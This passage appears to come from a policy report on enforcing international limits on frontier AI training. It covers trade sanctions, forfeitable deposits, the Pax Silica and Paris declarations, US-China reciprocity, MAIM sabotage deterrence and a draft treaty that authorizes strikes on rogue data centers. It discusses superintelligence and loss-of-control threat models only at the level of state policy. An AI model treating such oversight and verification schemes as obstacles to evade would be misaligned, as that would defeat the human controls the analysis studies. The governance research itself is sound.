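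Members still differ greatly in their power to carry out the sanction. In 2007 arbitrators ruled that Antigua and Barbuda could retaliate by up to $21 million a year for American restrictions on online gambling. Tariffs on American goods would mostly have hurt Antigua's own consumers, so the arbitrators let it suspend some protection of American copyrights and patents instead. Antigua held back for years, and the United States did not remove the restrictions. Large members can hurt one another, but the process is slow. The United States complained about European aid to Airbus in 2004 and received permission to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of trade a year in 2019.

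Because the retaliation only matches the harm, it resembles Iklé's restorative measures. It does not compensate for earlier losses, so a violator can keep what it gained while the case was pending. A single member can also disable the common body. From December 2019, the WTO's appeals body could not hear cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, so a losing government could stall a dispute by appealing.

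The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, used trade restrictions to attract members. It banned trade in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty unless they followed its rules anyway. A country that stayed out would lose more suppliers and export markets as others joined, which made joining more attractive. A fund also paid developing countries' switching costs, and every UN member eventually joined.

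It is unclear how much the trade measures contributed to this success. The largest producers were already developing substitutes, and for rich countries the benefits of protecting the ozone layer far exceeded the costs. An agreement on AI could require the leading powers to give up much more.

The protocol also provides an unusually close parallel to an undeclared training run. *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that emissions of a banned gas had been rising since about 2012. A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government moved against illegal production, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply, without trade sanctions. Public evidence helped because the government did not want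 to defend the factories. But the emissions had continued for several years, and the gas did not give anyone a strategic lead.

*Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) models a club whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same tariff on all goods from non-members. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton with tariffs of up to 10 percent. Without a tariff, the club dissolved because every region preferred that the others cut emissions. Tariffs of a few percent were enough to bring in nearly all regions at $25 a ton, but even a 10 percent tariff was not enough at $100.

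A modest tariff can benefit the country that imposes it, partly by lowering the price of imports, so members of this club can punish outsiders without sacrificing anything. This makes tariffs an attractive answer to the free-rider problem, but the model leaves out retaliation, which a large country would almost certainly attempt. Refusing to sell chips also lacks the tariff's main advantage, because the seller loses revenue.

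### Why a good compliance record can mislead

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that treaty violations more often come from vague rules, limited capacity and slow domestic change than from a decision to cheat, so treaty bodies should help members comply instead of threatening them. By this reasoning, an AI agreement might seem to need little enforcement if most states comply with most treaties and sanctions are rare.

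Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that states mostly sign shallow agreements, which require little beyond what they would have done anyway. High compliance with such agreements does not show that deeper ones can also work without punishment. The more an agreement restrains its members, the more a member usually gains by breaking it while others comply, and the stronger the enforcement it needs.

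For example, suppose that in the repeated game each of two states gets 4 without an agreement. A rule that only requires them to report training runs might raise this to 5 for both and give a cheater 5.5. The threshold is then 0.5/1.5, or 0.33. A strict cap on compute might give each state 8 if both observe it, but give 20 to a state that trains while the other holds back. Its threshold is 12/16, or 0.75, and rises to 0.93 if violations stay hidden for four rounds. The cap produces much larger gains for both states but is much harder to sustain.

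Both views can be right, but about different members. A middle power that misses a filing deadline may need technical help, whereas a superpower that expects to win the race needs a reason not to race. Early success with reporting rules would therefore be weak evidence that the same members would obey a cap.

### Deposits that a violator forfeits

Members could reduce the need for later sacrifices by collecting the penalty in advance. The best-known working system is proof of stake, in which the people who help run a blockchain, called validators, deposit money that they lose if they cheat. On Ethereum, each validator deposits at least 32 units of the currency. If a validator signs two conflicting versions of the record, anyone can submit the two signed messages as evidence, and the software then takes part of the deposit and expels the validator. The penalty grows if many validators do this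 at around the same time, and it can reach the whole deposit if together they hold a third of the money at stake.

No judge has to interpret the evidence, because signing two contradictory statements is itself the offense. Some AI violations could be detected the same way. If a developer signed a declaration of 8 × 10^24 operations while its chips signed records that added up to 4 × 10^25, a program could compare the figures and confiscate the deposit within minutes. A program could also act on a missed proof deadline, but it could not distinguish a violation from a disk failure. Even contradictory signatures can be accidental. On Ethereum, most penalties for them seem to have fallen on operators who mistakenly ran the same key on two machines.

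A deposit makes a sanction nearly certain once a violation is found, but it does not establish that a violation occurred. Software cannot determine whether several jobs were really one training run, or whether a building contains chips. A person or committee has to supply those facts, which gives them much of a judge's power.

The deposit also has to be large enough to deter violations. If a violation is worth 100 to a developer that keeps the gain even when caught, and detection is 95 percent certain, the deposit must exceed about 105. A $300 million deposit that earned nothing would cost a developer about $15 million a year at 5 percent interest. Google could easily afford this, but a start-up might not be able to, so large deposits could strengthen the companies that already lead.

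The threat of losing a deposit doesn't deter actors that never posted one, such as states outside the agreement, smugglers, and secret, unregistered subsidiaries. Members could refuse to sell chips to anyone without a deposit, but the penalty would then be exclusion, which is difficult to organize.

States would also have to agree on who holds the money. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia had not posted this money as a deposit and may not have expected to lose access to it, but the freeze gave other governments good reason to be careful about where they keep their assets. A rival power would be unlikely to trust a deposit held in New York or Brussels. The two rivals could instead place some of their data centers in neutral countries, which would seize the chips after a confirmed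 violation. At $30,000 a chip, 20,000 chips would be worth $600 million. However, the neutral host would then face pressure from both sides.

### Who could join an AI club in late 2026

A club needs something that outsiders want and cannot easily get elsewhere. For AI this could be chips, access to advanced models and safety research, or customers. The governments with the most control over chips are the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. The European Union and other rich economies could add market access, which would matter to a developer that sells abroad but much less to one whose customers are mostly at home. Models that anyone can download are especially hard to shut out of a market.

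Such a club could influence a middle power more easily than a superpower, as invented figures illustrate. Suppose membership costs a middle power $100 million a year in checks and forgone training, and the country buys $5 billion worth of chips annually. A 3 percent surcharge on sales to non-members would cost it $150 million a year, so joining would be cheaper. A superpower that each year values its freedom to train at $50 billion and buys $10 billion worth of foreign chips would not join even if the surcharge were 100 percent, because that would cost it only $10 billion. The surcharge might also lead it to build its own chips sooner.

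#### The San Francisco Declaration

On November 15, 2026, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains as part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that began in December 2025. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) lists the partners as Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, the United Kingdom, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The ten countries agreed to cooperate to protect sensitive technologies, such as software, components and manufacturing knowledge, and infrastructure such as ports and energy networks. They also called for stronger enforcement of each country's own protective policies and proposed five working groups.

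The signatories are home to the leading designers of AI chips and makers of their memory, but not to TSMC or ASML. 박 (2026), in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, reports that the US official in charge, Jacob Helberg, expected Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands, ASML's home country, to sign a week later. Taiwan takes part in the wider initiative, which Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, describes as 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan. Bean also notes criticism that the group is non-binding, US-centered, and inconsistent in leaving out countries such as Canada and Mexico.

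The declaration creates no automatic tariffs or trade bans and no treaty-like obligations, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). According to Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the State Department announced in March that it intended to provide $250 million for a Pax Silica fund, but public records do not show how much of this Congress has approved or the department has spent.

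The State Department's proposed "Silicon Highway" resembles the merchant court. In August the department invited bids for the system, which would begin in Panama and could receive up to $50 million. It would verify shipments cryptographically, use AI to assess their risk, and process qualifying cargo faster, which would give companies a private reason to submit to checks. Bureaucracy Times asks who would correct errors and how the system would treat companies that lose trusted status. The merchant court raises a similar problem, since merchants would have needed protection from a dishonest judge.

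The coalition's members have not agreed to limit or declare their own training runs, which is a larger obstacle to using it for AI safety. The coalition excludes China to keep technology from hostile actors, and China could not get in by accepting inspections. Outcasting changes behavior only if the outcast can return by complying. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, calls the group "an exclusive small circle" and urges the United States to choose open cooperation. It argues that excluding China will raise costs and deprive the members' companies of markets. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the cost to sellers is real and may tempt members to leave enforcement to others.

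#### The Paris Call

By contrast, the Paris Call, signed six days earlier, contains safety commitments, but its signatories control little that a violator needs. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta are not on the list. Japan and the United Kingdom are the only governments that originally signed both declarations.

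Developers that signed the Paris Call promised to disclose known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, even during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. All signatories agreed to share information about serious incidents and to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA considers the declaration too weak to enforce. The declaration names no penalty for companies that break their promises, and developers keep control of the shutdown mechanisms.

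Still, shared evaluation methods and incident reports would help other members learn of problems sooner, which matters most for reciprocity and outcasting. The governments could add a consequence later, for instance by buying AI services only from companies that keep the commitments. This would give Microsoft and OpenAI a reason to comply, but would give none to a developer whose government is outside the group.

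### The United States and China

Two rivals of similar strength can enforce an agreement between them without organizing anyone else. Each is the main victim of the other's violations and can respond immediately, so neither can leave the punishment to a third party. They also need no court with authority over them, which suits both. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States jointly stressed the principle of state consent and warned the International Criminal Court and similar bodies against abusing their jurisdiction (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). None of the declaration's four points is about AI.

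The nuclear testing pause that began in late 1958 is a useful precedent. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing without a treaty or any system of inspection, and the pause held for almost three years. On September 1, 1961, the Soviet Union resumed testing after secret preparations, and it carried out more than 50 tests in about two months. The United States needed no one's permission to respond and resumed testing two weeks after the first Soviet test, but the Soviet Union had gained a head start by preparing early, and the pause was over. Two years later the three countries restored some restraint by signing a treaty that banned all tests except those underground.

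Resuming AI training in response to a violation would be just as quick and credible, but it would have the weakness Iklé saw in restorative measures. The renewed race would also harm the twelve smaller members, who would have had no say in it.

The two governments can also respond to violations in other fields. Their truce over tariffs, chips and rare earths is already reciprocal, since each suspended measures that were hurting the other. If one side violated an AI agreement, the other could withdraw part of that truce. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that at their November meeting in Shenzhen, President Trump and President Xi agreed to keep the truce in place after it expires in January, and discussed tariff cuts on roughly $60 billion of trade. Trade penalties can be graduated, whereas the choice between restraint and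 racing is all or nothing. However, linking AI to trade also means that a quarrel over soybeans could endanger the limits on training. China would also find it hard to tell a penalty for a violation from ordinary trade policy, such as the tighter restrictions on advanced chips that the United States imposed just before the meeting.

So far the United States and China have made almost no specific commitments that either could reciprocate. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports one point of agreement, that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, but compliance would be extremely difficult to verify from outside. In September the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other of incidents, but Stan notes that the American announcement does not define an incident. EconoTimes'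 *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

Even so, the channel could become useful for enforcement. Reciprocity is fragile when a false alarm looks like cheating, and a direct line would let one side ask about a failed check before retaliating. The governments would have to agree on which events require an explanation and how soon it is due. They would also need rules that both can check. In a November 2026 paper, Shih and colleagues, a team of American, Chinese and other researchers, propose turning broad goals for AI into concrete claims and developing equipment to test them in ways both countries trust. They leave the practical arrangements to further research and to talks with governments and companies.

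## Threats of sabotage and military force between rivals

If a rival answers a violation only by resuming its own training, the violator keeps its head start. A rival that fears the head start enough may use sabotage or force to stop the project without going through any court or council, which lawyers call self-help. Israel used force in this way against a Syrian reactor in 2007, as did Israel and the United States against Iran in 2025. In both cases the attackers had nuclear weapons and their target did not, whereas in the hypothetical case the developer's home state could retaliate.

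Self-help of this kind has a weak legal basis. The UN Charter forbids states from using force against one another unless the Security Council authorizes it or they act in self-defense, and Article 51 recognizes self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". A training run is not an armed attack, so a state that bombed a data center to stop one would have to argue that waiting for an attack would have been too late, and many governments reject that argument.

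### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such attacks could deter states from trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper calls this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that alone possessed superintelligence might develop weapons that cancel out its rivals' nuclear forces, and a state that lost control of such a system would endanger everybody. Rivals therefore have a reason to sabotage any project that comes close, and a state that expects sabotage has less reason to start one.

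The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that MAIM can therefore deter even if the victim never learns who sabotaged it. Besides threats, the paper recommends talks about which activities would provoke a response, and inspections that could eventually supplement spying and sabotage.

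The argument depends on four assumptions, all of which critics have disputed: rivals can see a dangerous project, they can disrupt it, others believe they would, and the response stays limited.

#### Whether a rival can see the project

Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. A satellite can show a data center but not what the systems inside it are working on. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that chips and data centers are poor guides to progress because better algorithms can make up for missing hardware. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors.

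Arnold worries that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and sabotage a harmless project, or might miss a new model design that puts China far ahead. Closer spying would help, but an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often steal the results too, so the rival may treat the spying as hostile.

*Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out another problem. AI takes over research gradually, so there may be no day on which a rival clearly crosses from permitted to forbidden work. Abecassis also finds the plan circular, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to win inspection rights, but a state may need those inspections to know when its threat applies.

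Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, and that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. But a recursion would happen indoors, so it would be harder to notice than a national blackout. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers, which outsiders can observe more easily.

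#### Whether sabotage would stop it

Frontier AI looks vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja note that it depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily, fragile supply chains, and laboratories with lax security. Abecassis accepts that a rival could do damage but expects mostly delay, because developers watch their training runs closely and can go back to an earlier copy of the model. In the tabletop exercises he describes, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, and AI development slowed but never stopped, though he acknowledges that the sample is small.

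Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a more basic objection. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. This is a form of Iklé's complaint about restorative measures. If a project costs 300 and success is worth 10,000, a state indifferent to risk gives up only if sabotage has at least a 97 percent chance of working (1 − 300/10,000).

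Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threats would be useful even if a state continued its project. The state would have to spend money on protection, it might choose less dangerous methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. They also doubt that any state would race regardless of the consequences if it expected such a response. These benefits are much weaker than deterrence, and a government relying on them would still need a way to stop the project.

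Experts also disagree about whether states should protect their projects from sabotage. MAIM's supporters discourage heavy protection because rivals could see it as preparation for a bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat, which would be dangerously unstable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends making the AI ecosystem more resilient. It draws on developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry, in which forces that could survive a first strike gave both sides less reason to launch one. Protection would probably discourage small attacks, but a state that still feared for its survival would be left with only large ones.

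#### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Openly attacking a nuclear power's data center would risk war, so a rival might dismiss a threat to do so as a bluff. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear weapons program before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, even though China could not yet have retaliated with nuclear weapons.

Peter Wildeford, Oscar Delaney and Abecassis doubt that governments would recognize the stakes in time to consider aggressive measures. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and military cyber units already routinely spy on rivals and prepare disruptions. This supports the claim that states will have the means to attack, but it is little evidence of whether a president would order an attack. Abecassis asked in 2025 why states had not already gone beyond export controls and used threats or sabotage to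 stop AI progress. Perhaps no project had yet looked threatening enough, or governments found the risks too high.

Rehman and colleagues also call the threat "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the coercion begins with the state that seeks total dominance, and they expect international norms to change as governments understand the danger. Until then, a government that carried out the threat could expect little support from its allies.

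#### Whether the response would stay limited

MAIM includes an escalation ladder that runs from small covert acts to open attacks, giving the target several chances to back down. The most severe steps extend beyond AI to other assets. Abecassis thinks states would be drawn toward these steps, because delay alone cannot outweigh the prospect of world dominance. The threat would then change from denial, which makes a project fail, to punishment, which hurts the state in other ways. Strategists usually consider denial more stable.

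Fear could also lead states to escalate. Arnold describes a spiral in which each side expects the other to attack once superintelligence looks close, and therefore wants to attack first. Hendrycks and Khoja think this pressure would exist anyway. A state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. But they argue that clear signals and agreed steps would make attacks less likely.

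They compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. The comparison is not reassuring, since a second war followed the 2025 strikes within nine months, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. But restraint must hold even when one side suspects the other of cheating, so it depends heavily on verification.

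### A treaty that authorizes force

Other proposals would make the threat part of a treaty. In 2023 MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI, with signatories willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that military force may be necessary against a state determined to continue development.

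*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft agreement that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side can refuse. The run in the hypothetical case would cross the upper limit on its second day.

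The limits prevent much of the argument over what counts as a dangerous project. Under the draft, members assume that any unauthorized development above the limits aims at superintelligence, whatever the developer says. An Enforcer would need to measure compute, which is difficult, but would not have to judge the model's capabilities or anyone's intentions for it.

#### What happens before an attack

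A member that suspects another can demand an explanation. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer. If doubt remains, an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China, can order a challenge inspection, and the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. This process is very fast by the standards of nuclear diplomacy. If a member demanded an explanation on day 22 of the hypothetical training run, inspectors could arrive on about day 28, when the model would be 47 percent trained.

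If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. These range from cyber operations and chip seizures to military attacks on AI facilities. Members should normally try restricting trade, freezing assets, imposing visa bans and appealing to the UN Security Council first, but they may skip these steps in an emergency.

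A member may act without the council's approval if it has "credible evidence" that someone is working toward superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and the member must publicly explain its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping. It may not annex territory or try to change the regime. Other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these rules, and the council reviews every action afterwards.

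The review would do little to restrain the two leading powers. The council acts by consensus, so it apparently could not find an American attack unjustified without an American vote. China could likewise block an inspection of a Chinese data center. The two could act together against any other country without facing a veto. If the invented agreement copied these rules, its twelve smaller members would have the right to take Protective Actions but no vote on whether someone had abused that right.

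#### States that stay out

The draft treats non-members more harshly than most arms control treaties do. Only members may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and members deny those chips to everyone else. A non-member that develops forbidden AI is subject to the same Protective Actions as a member that breaks the rules. A member that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its larger clusters during that time, and it can still be attacked after it leaves.

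Scher and colleagues argue that this severity is justified because a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. They made the use of force explicit because they think clear consequences deter better and written rules can limit abuse. Their precedents include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and the strikes on Iran in 2025. They caution that precedents show a measure is possible, not that it works. Both cases support this caution, since inspectors lost access to Iraq for years after the bombing and lost most of their access to Iran after the strikes.

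The agreement's proponents concede that the political will for it does not exist yet. A state that does not share their view of the risk would mainly see the two strongest AI powers giving themselves permission to attack it.

#### A plan that relies more on licensing

*A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, similarly aims to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. Its second stage would create international institutions that can survive both rivalry between states and AI development that breaks the rules. Scher and colleagues set no end date in their draft, but they would lift the restrictions once AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous.

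Koopmanschap and Barten compared the technical measures in *A Narrow Path* and the MIRI draft. Both include inspectors, official approval before training, a register of chip locations, and kill switches. *A Narrow Path* adds licenses for developers or users and customer checks by companies that rent out compute. The MIRI draft has neither, but it gathers chips into monitored facilities, protects whistleblowers, and allows challenge inspections. *A Narrow Path* depends more on each government policing its own companies, while the MIRI draft depends more on rival governments watching each other.

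Kill switches could stop a data center without an attack, unless the host state had disabled them. *A Narrow Path* expects its institutions to remain stable "with correct execution", but the difficult case is a powerful member that no longer wants to carry out the plan. MIRI's draft does address that case, though its answer is a war that few governments would choose.

### What better verification would change

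Accurate verification could prevent attacks based on mistaken suspicion. Suppose that a government loses M if its rival completes a forbidden project, that an attack costs 100 in damage and escalation, and that the attack always works. If x is the chance that the project is real, attacking pays when

x × M > 100

When M is 1,000, the government attacks once it is more than 10 percent sure that a rival is guilty. At that threshold, nine out of ten attacks would hit an innocent rival.

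Suppose the government starts out 20 percent sure that its rival is in violation, and that a check catches 95 percent of violations and wrongly fails 0.5 percent of honest Provers, the rates used earlier. A pass would lower the government's suspicion to about 1.2 percent, and a failure would raise it to 98 percent.

| Loss if the rival succeeds | Suspicion needed to attack | No check (20%) | Check passed (1.2%) | Check failed (98%) |
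|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 33% | Wait | Wait | Attack |
| 1,000 | 10% | Attack | Wait | Attack |
| 10,000 | 1% | Attack | Attack | Attack |

In the middle row, an honest rival avoids attack by passing the check. In the top row, the government would tolerate a vague suspicion but would attack after a failed check, so the check makes the threat more exact. In the bottom row, the government is so afraid that it would attack even a rival that passed. It would hold back only if the check were more accurate or if it had reason to doubt that an attack would succeed. If attacks worked only half the time, the suspicion needed to justify one in that row would double to 2 percent, and a rival that passed would be safe.

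The calculation is too simple because it omits a government's option to ask for a pause or a second check instead of attacking. It also omits hidden sites, which the check does not cover.

#### Targets

Verification also shows potential attackers where a rival's chips are. Under the MIRI draft, members would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared facilities within 120 days, and update a register of the chips' types, numbers and locations every 90 days. Scher and colleagues consider this exposure useful because concentrated chips are easier to monitor and disable. They argue that a state that knows this has less reason to break out of the agreement.

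The register would reveal little about the largest data centers that satellites cannot already show, but more about smaller sites and those that belong to armed forces or intelligence agencies. The draft allows different monitoring methods for these sites, though other members may suspect that the exceptions hide violations.

Careful design could reduce the exposure. Signal-timing checks, which MIRI's summary of verification methods also describes, might confirm that a chip is in the right country without revealing its address. A government could also publish a hash of each entry in its register and reveal only the entries that inspectors pick at random. Neither method would protect a site once inspectors had visited it.

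#### Pretexts

A government that already wanted to attack could use a failed check as a respectable reason, as Israel may have done in 2025 with the IAEA Board's finding on Iran. Evidence that anyone can check would make it harder to invent a violation, but a government could still exaggerate one, for example by treating an expired signing key as proof of a secret project.

An attack may also destroy the means of ending the conflict. Under the MIRI draft, Protective Actions end when the coalition confirms that the forbidden work has stopped. If the attack wrecked the meters and network taps at the site, or the victim expelled the inspectors, nobody could confirm this. The attacker would then have to trust its own intelligence or keep attacking.

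### Who could use this power

Self-help is decentralized by the definition used for collective enforcement. Either rival power can act against the other without permission, and no council can order or prevent the response.

Very few states could credibly threaten such an attack. A small member of the hypothetical agreement might detect the undeclared run, but it could not credibly threaten a superpower's data centers, whereas either superpower could threaten a data center on the small member's territory. It is therefore still true that only a few actors can impose a consequence on the strongest party, which is the third premise of the argument that coercion stays centralized. The states that can attack are also the hardest to punish for attacking without good reason.

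The group of states able to threaten sabotage or military force is somewhat larger than that of the leading AI powers. A nuclear-armed state with no frontier developers of its own could threaten states that do have them, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear Russia might. This would give it a kind of veto over the most dangerous projects, which could restrain two leading AI powers that had agreed to exempt themselves from the rules.

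Each additional state with that power also increases the chance of a mistaken attack. If five states each had an independent 5 percent chance a year of attacking by mistake, the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 23 percent a year (1 − 0.95^5). Although many governments can safely examine a proof, it is much more dangerous for many to be able to use force in response to one.
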